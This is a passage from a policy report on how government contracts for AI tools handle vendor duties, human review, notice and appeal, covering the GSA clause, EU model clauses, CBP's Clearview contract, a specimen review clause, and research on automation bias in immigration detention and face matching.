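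A vendor must still report certain changes to the LLM within seven days, including those that materially worsen its performance or weaken its guardrails. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that the seven days run from when the vendor identifies the change, so the report does not give the agency advance warning. Suppose an update made a case-sorting tool worse at reading handwritten asylum forms and the vendor noticed a month later. The agency would have sorted a month of forms with the faulty version, and the clause would not require the agency to recheck them.

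Before replacing a model, the vendor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new version alongside the old one for at least thirty days if it is a major version, or fifteen if it is minor. If another company controls the model and withdraws it, the vendor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement once it is available.

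**Documentation.** The March draft let agencies request documents including the system's decision-making logic, known biases and limitations, performance figures, and anything else needed for the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires. The last item was the most useful for a high-impact purchase, since an agency can hardly assess a product without information from the vendor. But GSA limited requests to existing commercial documentation, so a vendor that had never measured its error rate for darker-skinned faces would have had no figure to provide. The draft also barred the government from disclosing confidential documents unless the law specifically required it, which would have made it harder for a defendant to see such figures.

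The June draft added an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The exception may be reasonable for a model's internal design. It would do more damage if vendors also treated test results as trade secrets, because an agency needs those results to decide how much to trust an output.

The final clause requires the vendor to make "reasonable efforts" to design the LLM so that it puts accuracy and objectivity first when users want facts, and the LLM must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The clause sets no error rate, so an agency that wants one has to negotiate it. The government can run its own automated tests on the system as its staff actually use it. The March version required the vendor to provide the tools for those tests, but the final clause requires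 only its best efforts to provide them. The government can suspend use of the LLM at any time. If it terminates the contract for cause, the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order's value.

### Oversight, notice and appeal in the GSA text

The "Human Oversight" paragraph in the March draft requires the vendor to give the government ways to oversee the system, intervene in it and trace what it did, but does not require officials to use them. The final clause keeps a version of the tracing duty for agentic systems. Zava describes it as requiring a summary of the steps, sources and human-reviewer access that the system recorded, and the clause states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

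The March draft does not forbid officials from acting on an AI output alone. It also does not require anyone to tell a person that AI played a part in their case, or to hear an appeal. Every notice in the draft, including the one due within 72 hours of a security incident, goes to the government. Neither Zava nor Will reports that the final version has a term on sole reliance, notice to the affected person or appeal.

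GSA's clause could have required vendors to build features that an appeal needs, such as a saved, unalterable copy of the original query and result. GSA was willing to specify features in that much detail. In the March draft, it directed vendors to provide direct links to the material that the AI had retrieved, with relevant excerpts. The appeal procedure for deportation cases wouldn't belong in a clause for all buyers of AI, because the agency that makes the decision is the one that can reverse it.

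One March provision might even have weakened a safeguard. It gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's discretionary policies. A company that designed its software to withhold a face match until the user entered other evidence would have risked breaching it.

Four civil liberties and technology groups wrote jointly to GSA in the summer: the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that one of their main concerns was the "unbiased AI principles" in the drafts. Under the March version, vendors were to keep AI neutral and free of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The principles came from a 2025 executive order, and critics thought officials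 could use them to put political pressure on vendors.

GSA largely accepted this objection. It cut the list of principles and the ban on partisan judgments. If asked, vendors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to the principles, and the government can still test an LLM for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the reduced version would do significantly less harm, but that an official could still use it to coerce a vendor. This dispute over chatbot output took up much of the public debate about the clause, which by then no longer covered face recognition.

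### Model clauses elsewhere

European public buyers can use a more detailed set of model contractual clauses. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025 to match the AI Act, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other AI. The clauses are voluntary, and a buyer attaches them to an ordinary contract, which still has to settle price, liability and intellectual property.

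The full version turns the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into promises from the supplier to the buyer. A police force that signs the clauses now can hold its supplier to similar duties before the Act's own duties apply in December 2027.

The table compares the two standard texts on the six safeguards.

| Safeguard | GSA clause | EU clauses for high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Vendor provides the means of oversight (March); access to recorded steps in agentic systems (final) | Supplier designs the system so that people can oversee it |
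| Accuracy | Vendor makes reasonable efforts; agency may test | Supplier delivers an appropriate level of accuracy |
| Corroboration | Vendor shows the sources that the AI retrieved, which an official could check | No separate duty to find independent evidence |
| Records | Vendor provides tools for records (March) and an audit trail for agentic systems (final) | Supplier builds in automatic logging |
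| Notice | No duty to the affected person in the March draft | Supplier helps the buyer explain an outcome to the affected person |
| Appeal | No duty in the March draft | No appeal procedure; the explanation may help a challenge |

Both texts place nearly all the duties on the supplier. The European clauses go further on explanation, but they require the supplier to help the public body, so a traveller flagged by a border system would benefit only if the border agency asked the supplier for an explanation and passed it on. The bigger difference is scope, since the European clauses are meant for face recognition and risk assessment as well as language models.

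Australia's federal government also publishes model clauses, and its Digital Transformation Agency has issued version 2.0. *What You Need To Know About Australia's AI Model Clauses* (Baig, 2026) presents them as a comprehensive contractual framework. The clauses deal separately with suppliers that use AI to deliver a service and suppliers that deliver an AI system. An address-finding company that uses AI behind the scenes belongs to the first group, which GSA's final clause leaves out by default.

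Most US cities and counties cannot draft terms this long for each purchase. The GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local governments that began in San José, California, offers them a template vendor agreement. In a companion fact sheet, the vendor describes how its system works, what data trained it and how well it performs. A police department that attached both documents to its contract would have a written accuracy claim to test. If a vendor said that nobody else asked for such terms, a small city could point to the coalition's other members.

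A practical weakness of all these models is that a buyer has to choose to use them. GSA's clause is mandatory for GSA's own contracting officers, but it is the only one that leaves out face matching.

### The CBP contract with Clearview

CBP had no AI clause to guide it when it wrote its February 2026 statement of work for Clearview's face search, which contains no terms on match accuracy, human review or sole reliance. The statement covers fifteen one-year licences at $15,000 each, $225,000 in total, for Border Patrol intelligence staff who work with the National Targeting Center.

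Under the section headed "Testing", Clearview must certify that the licences work before delivery and that the data "can be always accessed". Neither requirement covers whether searches return the right person. The documentation section obliges the company to provide "existing documents" when CBP requests them, so CBP could ask for past test reports but not for a new test on the kind of photographs it uses.

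Under its contract with CBP, Clearview sends one invoice for the full year thirty days after the award, and it can prove delivery with a screenshot or a notice that the licences are active. CBP therefore pays for access. By the time its analysts learn how often the tool's results are misleading, the agency will probably have no payment left to withhold until the next option year.

Most of the document is an addendum of standard security and technology terms. Clearview must report a known or suspected leak of sensitive information within an hour of discovering it. If the contractor hosts a DHS system, it must staff a security centre at all hours, manage firewalls and keep certain log files online for 180 days and offline for three years. Those logs cover infrastructure devices, physical access and anti-malware software, and the retention term does not mention face searches.

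Much of this text clearly came from other purchases. The supply-chain terms require new equipment and a packing slip in every container, although CBP is buying a web login that arrives by email. The accessibility section wrongly names TRM Labs, a company whose software traces cryptocurrency, and still contains the template's instruction to "include in the SOW". The acronym list defines ship-tracking and commercial telemetry terms that don't appear in the Clearview tasks.

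The copied clauses can help protect people from the harm a data leak could cause, but they cover no other kind of harm. They apply to the photographs that analysts upload because the document's definition of personal information lists facial images. If hackers took a traveller's photograph from Clearview's system, CBP could order the company to notify the traveller within five business days, pay for at least eighteen months of credit monitoring and open a call centre. But the contract would not require anyone to tell the traveller if an analyst wrongly matched the same photograph to a wanted person.

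The audit terms are limited in the same way. They let DHS and its inspector general enter Clearview's facilities, examine its databases and speak to its staff, but only for purposes related to the security of government data and computer systems or to evidence of computer crime. An inspector would need another basis for a visit to measure false matches.

The training terms require the contractor's employees to take yearly courses in information security and privacy. No task in the contract requires Clearview to teach CBP's analysts how to judge a match, including how blur or a difference in age affects the results, though CBP may train its analysts itself.

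One passage in CBP's contract with Clearview requires the product's design to conform to "all DHS and CBP policies and guidelines". The rest of the sentence limits these to policies issued by the chief information officers, technology officers and architects, and its examples are technical standards for software. If one of those officers issued a rule about how a screen must display uncertain matches, CBP could argue that Clearview had to follow it. A rule about what an analyst must do before stopping someone would remain an internal matter for CBP, because it concerns the analyst's conduct and not the product's design.

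Under the other passage, Clearview must help DHS complete its privacy assessments and, where needed, the public notice that the Privacy Act requires for a system of records. This is the closest the contract comes to openness about ordinary use. The public can learn from such a notice that a system exists, but a traveller cannot learn from it whether an analyst searched for their face.

CBP could improve the contract without renegotiating all of it. If Clearview's software records rejections, it would be easy to add a column to the monthly usage report showing how many matches each analyst rejected. Supervisors could then spot an analyst who ran hundreds of searches and never rejected a match. Adding an accuracy threshold or a hold on unreviewed matches would require a formal amendment.

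CBP's statement of work has pages of security terms but no rules for how analysts use a match. The police purchase in North Port, Florida, would incorporate Clearview's code of conduct for users, giving officers written rules that the federal contract lacks.

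## What a human-review clause has to specify

If a contract requires only "a human in the loop", an agency could comply by having a clerk click "confirm all" at the end of each shift. A useful clause specifies who reviews the AI's output, before what step, what information and how much time they get, what power they have to reject it, and what record of their reasons is kept. OMB's memorandum on high-impact AI requires only suitable human oversight, so a US buyer that wants any of these details has to write them into the contract. European law and the European model clauses offer more wording to borrow, though an agency could also comply with much of it without meaningful review.

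### Who reviews, and how many of them

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee, and it will apply to police and border systems from December 2027. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The supplier has to make this possible "as appropriate and proportionate". Another article of the Act requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need.

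Article 14 is most specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their faces or other features with a database. The agency may not act on a match until at least two "natural persons" (human beings, not algorithms) with suitable competence, training and authority have separately checked and confirmed it. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is the person in the passport.

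An agency could comply with little real checking. Under the Act's preamble, one of the two people may be the operator who ran the search, and automatic log entries may be enough to record both checks. A second officer who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match could simply click to confirm it, and the log entry would be the same as for a careful comparison. "Training" could be a half-hour online course, and "authority" could mean a job title whose holder nobody expects to challenge a supervisor. A contract can partly address these weaknesses by requiring the software to hide the first person's answer until the second has given theirs.

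The two-person rule also has an exception for the agencies most likely to use face recognition. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate. A border force not covered by such a law will need two people to confirm each match.

The exception has a practical rationale. If a station camera matches a passer-by to a wanted man, the passer-by may be gone before a second officer has looked at the picture. But police and border agencies can also detain someone on a wrong match. A contract could let one officer's confirmation justify keeping the person in view, but require two officers to confirm the match before an arrest. Article 14 does not prevent an exempt agency from buying software that works this way.

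The European Commission's voluntary *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) don't include the two-person check. Their oversight article repeats the five abilities almost word for word but omits the paragraph on biometric identification. It also refers to "the following types of measures" without listing any. In the Act, the two types are measures the supplier builds into the system and measures it identifies for the user to carry out. The model clause then describes only what the supplier must do, so the contract never obliges the buyer to assign a reviewer.

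Concrete measures are supposed to go in Annex F of the clauses, which is optional and contains only a heading and an instruction to describe them. If a police force leaves it blank, the supplier can argue that a reject button, a stop button and a manual with a paragraph on automation bias meet the general duty. The buyer can audit the supplier yearly, but this wouldn't reveal much more, because the audit tests whether the supplier has kept its promises, not whether officers look at the matches.

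### What has to wait for the review

The ban in Article 14 broadly covers any "action or decision" based on the identification, but an agency can still argue about what counts as an action. DHS defended its rating of the border surveillance towers by saying that they only alert agents. A police force could similarly call sending a patrol car "preparation" and hold the review while the car is on its way, when the officers already expect to find a suspect. A clause is harder to evade if it ties the review to an event in the software, such as a match leaving the reviewer's queue and becoming visible to anyone else.

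EU law on air passenger data requires officials to review a software match before they pass it on for action. Airlines send booking details, known as passenger name records, to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares them with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. Under the 2016 directive that set up the system, officials must individually review every positive match "by non-automated means", as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

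The directive left open how an official should carry out that review. A Belgian human-rights group challenged Belgium's version of the law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in June 2022. It upheld the directive but interpreted it as limiting the powers to what is "strictly necessary" (press release, CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19*, 2022).

The judgment, CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), turned the short phrase in the directive into a set of duties:

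- The unit must have clear, precise and objective criteria for the review. Its staff use them to verify whether the match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates.
- The unit must document the review so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- The authorities that receive a match must take the reviewer's conclusion into account and, where relevant, prefer it to the software's.
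- The person affected must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court, a passage that *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads as introducing a duty to notify people.

The court had good reason to take the manual check seriously, because in the 2018 and 2019 figures it cited, reviewers found that the automated matches were wrong for at least five of every six people flagged. Without the check, the police would have received all of those names.

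The requirement for criteria is the most useful part of the judgment for a contract drafter, because criteria establish what the reviewer must compare. But a unit could formally meet the requirement with a criterion such as "the match appears valid", which only restates the question. A better criterion for a database hit would be that the full name, date of birth and passport number all match the entry and the entry is still in force. A buyer could have the supplier display those fields side by side and require the reviewer to give an answer for each. The judgment binds member states, not software companies, so the supplier has this duty only if the contract creates it.

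Reviewing a hit against general criteria is harder. If the software flags a traveller because of their route and payment method, the official has no second record to compare and has to judge whether the pattern gives reason to suspect this person. The court set no minimum time for that judgment and did not require a second reviewer.

### What the reviewer sees

The European model clauses require the supplier to enable reviewers "to correctly interpret the AI System's output". A supplier can meet this requirement with a good manual, even if reviewers never consult it while working. Reviewers who have read the manual may still lack the information they need to tell whether a particular output is right. For example, an analyst who sees a face match and a score of 94, but not the web page the picture came from, can judge only whether the two faces look alike.

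Generated text makes the problem worse because a reviewer may read it instead of the evidence. In UK asylum cases, a Home Office tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o summarises interview transcripts, and another answers caseworkers' questions about country policy. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a briefing by the digital-rights campaign Open Rights Group, warns that both tools write new text and so can omit facts that matter to the decision. Suppose an applicant mentions once, near the end of a long interview, that the police had already detained her brother. If the summary leaves this out, a caseworker who reads only the summary cannot know that anything is missing.

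If each sentence of a summary links to the passage behind it, the caseworker can catch statements that the model invented or distorted. GSA's March draft would have required a similar feature. Links don't reveal omissions, though, because an omitted fact has no sentence to link from. Someone has to read the transcript to find those, which takes back some of the time the tool was bought to save. A contract could require the software to open the full transcript before it accepts a decision, although this wouldn't ensure that the caseworker reads it. An agency could also have a second caseworker decide a sample of cases from the transcript alone and compare the results.

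The UK government published guidance, its AI Playbook, in February 2025, before either tool was fully rolled out. The Home Office has since confirmed that it did not follow the Playbook's principles for these tools. Open Rights Group says the department referred to the tools' pilots when explaining why.

### The power to reject, and the reasons

Both Article 14 and the model clauses let the reviewer "disregard, override or reverse the output". A reject button formally satisfies this. How often staff use it depends partly on how much work rejecting an output creates for them, and the software determines much of that work.

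The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) applies rules to immigration records and recommends which case a caseworker should consider next and for what action. The caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International obtained the training materials after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* (2024) reported that officials had to explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and had more time to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one.

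If explaining a rejection takes one minute, an official who rejects 30 of 100 recommendations spends half an hour more than a colleague who accepts them all. The different time limits also favour acceptance, since they give staff longer to undo a mistaken rejection than a mistaken acceptance. Privacy International argued that this design, combined with heavy targets and backlogs, pushes officials towards approving recommendations without much thought. The disclosed materials support its description of the screen, but they don't show how often officials accepted a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected. Measuring how far reviewers defer to software would require experiments.

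The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that it encourages staff to reject any recommendation they think inappropriate and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because a member of staff still has to enter it in the main casework system. The department also checks a random sample of data from the rules every year. It denied that IPIC recommends whether to grant an application or bail, and said the tool helps decide which case to work on.

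Those points matter, especially the separate step before any action, but none of them answers the complaint about explanations. Staff can be free to reject recommendations and still find accepting them easier, and targets for the number of cases completed would reward speed even if nobody counted rejections. The separate step protects people only if the official who enters the action looks at the case again, instead of copying across a recommendation they have already accepted.

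The ICO accepted the Home Office's account while deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents. It did not rule on whether the reviews satisfied data-protection law. Privacy International (2025) raised that question in August 2025 in a formal complaint covering IPIC and a second tool used in the electronic monitoring of migrants.

There is a reasonable argument for asking staff to explain more when they reject a recommendation, because developers need to know why a rule produced a bad one and they learn little from an acceptance. But a person whose case moves to enforcement after an official accepts a recommendation needs to know why the official agreed, and IPIC's screen collects a reason only when the official rejects the recommendation and no action follows.

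A contract can remove the imbalance by requiring reviewers to give a reason whether they agree or disagree with the software, or by requiring no reason in either case and having supervisors question a random sample. Written reasons can also be empty. If the software offers a drop-down list with "reviewed and agreed" at the top, most reviewers will probably choose it. The European clauses require suppliers to build in logs of "events", but a log that records only the click would satisfy them. It is better to have reviewers record the fact that decided the matter, such as a scar visible in both photographs or a date of birth that didn't match.

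IPIC also shows the limits of contract remedies. The imbalance came from rules the Home Office developed internally, so no supplier was in breach. A department that builds its own tool has to put the same requirements in its internal specification.

### How much time

Article 14 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Neither Article 14 nor the model clauses specify how long a review should take. Promising "adequate time" in a contract doesn't solve this, since the agency can cut half of the staff without changing the wording.

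An agency can calculate how much time reviewers will have for each alert before it signs the contract. If a system produces 1,000 alerts a day and the agency has five reviewers on eight-hour shifts, they have 2,400 minutes in total, or 2.4 minutes per alert. This assumes that nobody takes a break, attends a meeting or falls ill. The table adds ordinary complications one at a time.

| Staffing | Time for each check |
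|---|---|
| Five reviewers, eight full hours each | 2.4 minutes |
| Each also spends 90 minutes on breaks, handovers and training | About 2 minutes |
| One of the five is also absent | About 1.6 minutes |
| Two people must also check every alert | About 47 seconds |

In 2.4 minutes, a reviewer could compare two photographs for obvious differences, check a name and date of birth against one other record, and type a sentence. That may be enough time to reject a match between a man of 25 and a man of 60, but not to read an interview transcript, telephone another agency, obtain a better photograph or establish whether someone still lives at an address. So if the criteria call for evidence from an independent source, reviewers will have to skip that step for most alerts.

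Reviewers need not spend the average time on every alert. If 900 of the alerts were plainly wrong and took one minute each to reject, the reviewers would have 1,500 minutes left for the other 100, or 15 minutes each. A system whose errors are easy to spot therefore needs fewer reviewers than one whose errors look convincing, and the buyer should find out which kind it has before fixing the number of reviewers. The European Commission's clauses help it do so by requiring the supplier to assess the necessary oversight measures in the technical documentation and, on request, to test the system in the buyer's environment. The buyer could use that test to time its own staff on real alerts.

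Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He blamed cuts to staff and contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring.

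He was talking about AI agents and network security, not decisions on individuals, and a week in detention can't be undone the way a badly configured network often can. At the same event Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to CBP's chief information officer, supported keeping humans in the loop. But budget cuts aren't limited to the Department of Agriculture. If an immigration agency lost two of its five reviewers and its software kept producing a thousand alerts a day, the remaining three would have 1.4 minutes for each alert.

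An agency in that position can hire more reviewers, accept less thorough reviews or reduce the number of alerts. Raising the score at which the software reports a match would reduce alerts but would miss some real matches. Agencies will often prefer less thorough reviews because these require no explicit decision and leave no record. A contract can make the agency choose openly by limiting how many alerts the software sends to each reviewer and holding the rest.

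### A specimen clause

The following clause is for a tool that returns face matches or recommendations about people. Nearly all of it describes software features, so that the agency can test them before it pays and the vendor is in breach if they are missing. The agency would still need an internal order requiring its officers to check the results properly.

> (a) The System shall not release an output to any other person or system until a reviewer whom the Agency has named and trained confirms it. (b) For a face match, two reviewers shall decide separately, and the System shall hide each decision until both reviewers have entered one. (c) The System shall show the original source material beside the output before accepting a decision. (d) The System shall require a reviewer who confirms or rejects an output to enter the fact that decided the matter, and shall preselect neither answer. (e)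 The System shall send no reviewer more than 40 outputs in a shift, and shall hold any unreviewed output. (f) The System shall block a rejected output unless a supervisor whom the Agency has named overrules the rejection and enters a reason. (g) Only a signed amendment to this contract may change these settings.

| Phrase | What it does |
|---|---|
| "shall not release an output" | Fixes the moment of review by an event in the software, so nobody has to argue about what counts as a decision |
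| "named and trained" | Rules out shared logins and lets a supervisor trace each decision to a person; the agency still has to set the standard of training |
| "decide separately" and "hide each decision" | Stops the second reviewer from simply following the first |
| "original source material" | Gives the reviewer the photograph, record or transcript itself as well as the software's version of it |
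| "the fact that decided the matter" | Makes "reviewed and agreed" an inadequate entry, though only a supervisor who reads the entries will notice |
| "whether confirming or rejecting" | Makes both answers cost about the same effort, unlike IPIC's screen |
| "no reviewer more than 40 outputs" | Allows 12 minutes for each output in an eight-hour shift; 1,000 recommendations a day would need 25 reviewers, and 1,000 face matches would need 50 |
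| "shall hold any output" | Prevents a backlog from turning into automatic approval; urgent matches may wait too, so the agency has to decide which ones reviewers see first |
| "block a rejected output" | Gives the rejection an effect, and puts a supervisor's name on any decision to go ahead anyway |
| "Only a signed amendment" | Stops a manager from raising the limit of 40 during a busy week without the contracting officer's signature |

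## Whether human review corrects errors

Reviewers may miss an AI tool's mistakes even when a contract gives them time, evidence and a working way to reject its output. The evidence on how often this happens comes from officers' recorded decisions at agencies that have used automated recommendations for years, and from experiments in which researchers know the right answer and can count the errors.

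### ICE's detention risk tool

In 2012, ICE began using the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain people while their deportation cases proceed. The program is simple by current standards: it adds up points under rules that ICE officials wrote. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) analysed 454,891 of the resulting decisions, obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

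It rates each person's danger to the public and flight risk. A criminal charge or conviction originally added two to seven points to the danger score, depending on its severity, and old convictions usually counted for less. A total of 0 to 4 meant low risk, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high. The flight risk score went up for things like breaking earlier release conditions and down for ties such as family or a stable address. A grid then turned the two ratings into one of four results: release, detention with the option of bond (a payment that secures release), detention without bond, or no recommendation. An ICE supervisor made the final decision in every case.

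ICE changed the scoring rules nineteen times between 2012 and 2016, by Koulish and Evans's count. In 2013, for example, someone with strong community ties and one recent conviction, for drug possession, would have scored two points for the conviction. That meant low danger, so the grid would have recommended release. In January 2014, ICE doubled the points for that offence to four and lowered the ceiling for low danger from four to three. The same person would then have been rated a medium danger, and the program would no longer have recommended release.

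ICE told its field offices that the 2014 changes to its risk assessment software would bring it closer to the decisions officers were already making, so supervisors would need to override it less often. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* cites a 2015 DHS review in which the override rate fell from nearly 22% in the first year to 7.6% after the changes. Because ICE had adjusted the software to agree with its reviewers, a buyer can't tell from the drop whether the software had become more accurate or whether the reviewers were right.

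In February 2015, ICE removed the bond recommendation and made a recent unauthorised entry worth 14 flight-risk points. Each tie that still counted subtracted one point, up to a maximum of five. A high rating began at nine points, so a recent arrival with every possible tie still rated high.

The last big change came in June 2017, when the program stopped recommending release for anyone. Supervisors had been overriding its advice increasingly often for people rated a low danger, from about 15% of cases in February to almost 40% in May. The rate dropped as soon as the rules changed. Koulish and Evans conclude that officers in effect trained the program through their overrides. The timing fits, but a new administration that wanted more detention could explain both the overrides and the new rules. The 2014 notice to field offices is better evidence for their view because ICE stated its aim in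 it.

Officers detained 73% of people without bond in the first period of the data and 92% in the last. They had less discretion than these figures suggest, because a statute required detention in about 18% of cases, and in a random sample more than half of the people were in fast-track removal or had an earlier removal order that ICE was reinstating.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, gets closer to isolating the software's effect by comparing decisions just before and just after the change of 5 June 2017. The people ICE arrested in early June were probably much like those it arrested in late May, so a sudden shift in outcomes suggests that the software caused it. The share who got release or bond fell from around 10% to around 5%.

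Hausman's figures also show that before the change, ICE officers overrode recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Afterwards, the program recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers kept following it. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers who ordered release against its advice. In one study that Hausman cites, judges setting bail in criminal cases overrode only 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. He suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain the difference. His data cannot separate the effect of removing the release option from the effect of changes that ICE made to the flight-risk scores at the same time.

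These officers could disagree with the computer, and did when it recommended release. A clause that lets reviewers reject an output helps the person affected only if the reviewers' employer accepts rejections in that person's favour.

### The New York lawsuit

Detained immigrants sued ICE's New York field office in February 2020, arguing that since mid-2017 it had had a policy of refusing to release nearly everyone. ICE denied having such a policy. Its lawyers said that a supervisor made each final decision after using the risk tool, and so considered everyone individually. Hellerstein (2020) granted a preliminary injunction in *Velesaca v. Decker*. His opinion compared ICE's account with the office's own data, which Hausman, then a doctoral student, had analysed for the plaintiffs.

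| Group | Result | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Released | 16% | Under 2% |
| Everyone | Offered bond | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Rated low on both danger and flight risk | Released | 40% | 3% |
| Rated low on both danger and flight risk | Offered bond | 7% | 1% |

ICE answered that 2,108 of the 2,477 people it arrested in the 2019 fiscal year had criminal records or pending charges. Hellerstein replied that ICE had not shown that this share rose sharply around 2017, so the share could not explain a sudden fall in releases. He ruled that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that the policy existed, which is a weaker finding than a verdict after trial. The government appealed and then withdrew the appeal in October 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*.

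The two sides settled in 2022. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, the settlement required officers to consider release in every covered case, document their assessment of each person, and take training. A careful drafter would put much the same duties in a human-review clause. Yet from the settlement to February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set bond for 0.4%, Newsday reports. Hellerstein ruled that ICE had not complied. The plaintiffs' lawyers counted one release and no bonds between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025).

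The data and the lawsuit cannot show how often the tool or the officers misjudged individuals, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have missed a hearing if released. Experiments avoid this problem.

### Face matching when the software answers first

People commonly get 20% to 30% of pairs wrong when judging whether two photographs show the same stranger, even with good pictures, and many professionals do no better than novices. The task is harder when software has picked out the most similar faces, because the wrong candidates are then lookalikes.

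In *Error rates in users of automatic face recognition software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested how well people review the results of a system for screening passport applications. Participants compared a photograph with eight candidates that the software had chosen. Fewer than 70% of their answers were correct, and in many of the errors they picked someone of the same sex, age group and race as the person in the photograph. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners scored about 20 percentage points higher.

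That study measured how well people choose from a list. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested how a stated answer affects them. The researchers gave 376 volunteers a paper survey with twelve difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The rest saw each pair labelled as already judged the same or different, by a computer in some copies and by a person in others. The researchers swapped the labels between copies so that every pair appeared with both answers.

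When two photographs showed different people, volunteers wrongly called them a match 25% of the time if the pair was labelled "same", 17% if it was labelled "different" and 19% if it had no label. Their ability to tell faces apart did not measurably change, but they needed less resemblance to accept a match when the pair was already labelled "same". The computer's labels had no more influence than the human ones, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than the computer's.

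The experiment partly supports Froude's claim that nobody can review an AI output without being influenced by it. The influence was moderate, and most volunteers still rejected most false matches. However, an analyst using a face-search tool sees only pairs that the software has rated as similar, so every pair on the screen in effect carries a "same" label.

Volunteers filling in a survey have little at stake, and Howard's labels were wrong half the time, much more often than a good commercial system would be. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) used a more realistic error rate. Its 129 participants, recruited online in the United States, judged 78 pairs of faces, each shown for two, five or ten seconds. They gave an answer, saw the system's answer and then gave a final one. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

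Participants were right on 65.3% of pairs by themselves and 78.9% after seeing the system's answer. The system helped them match faces, but they were a poor check on it, because its answers alone were right much more often. Participants rejected many correct answers and caught few of the wrong ones. On the pairs that the system got wrong, their accuracy fell after they saw its answer, by 31% in relative terms when they had ten seconds to look and by about 45% when they had two or five.

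The researchers expected people to accept more of the system's errors when hurried. People did accept slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with only two system errors at each speed, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The photographs also disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so participants could not look again. Reviewers might do better under a contract that requires both photographs to stay on screen.

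When the system was wrong, participants who had guessed at first switched to its answer on 33% of those pairs, compared with 6.7% for those who had felt certain. But in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, face masks made reviewers less accurate and more dependent on the software without making them less confident. A rule that sends a match to a second person only when the first feels unsure would therefore miss some of the cases that need a second review.

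Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Most laboratory studies use an even split, so they probably overstate how well reviewers catch mismatches when most of the pairs they see are correct matches.

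Their own experiments kept mismatches at 10% and used a system that got all 160 pairs right, so participants could have scored perfectly by copying its answers. No participant got a perfect score, even though they knew the system had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar faces.

### Public officials and algorithmic advice

Most of these participants were members of the public. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. When other sources gave warning signs about a prediction, participants in all three experiments were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert.

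In the second experiment, 904 members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whoever gave it. The experiment with civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it soon after a Dutch scandal in which the authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare-benefit fraud, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert.

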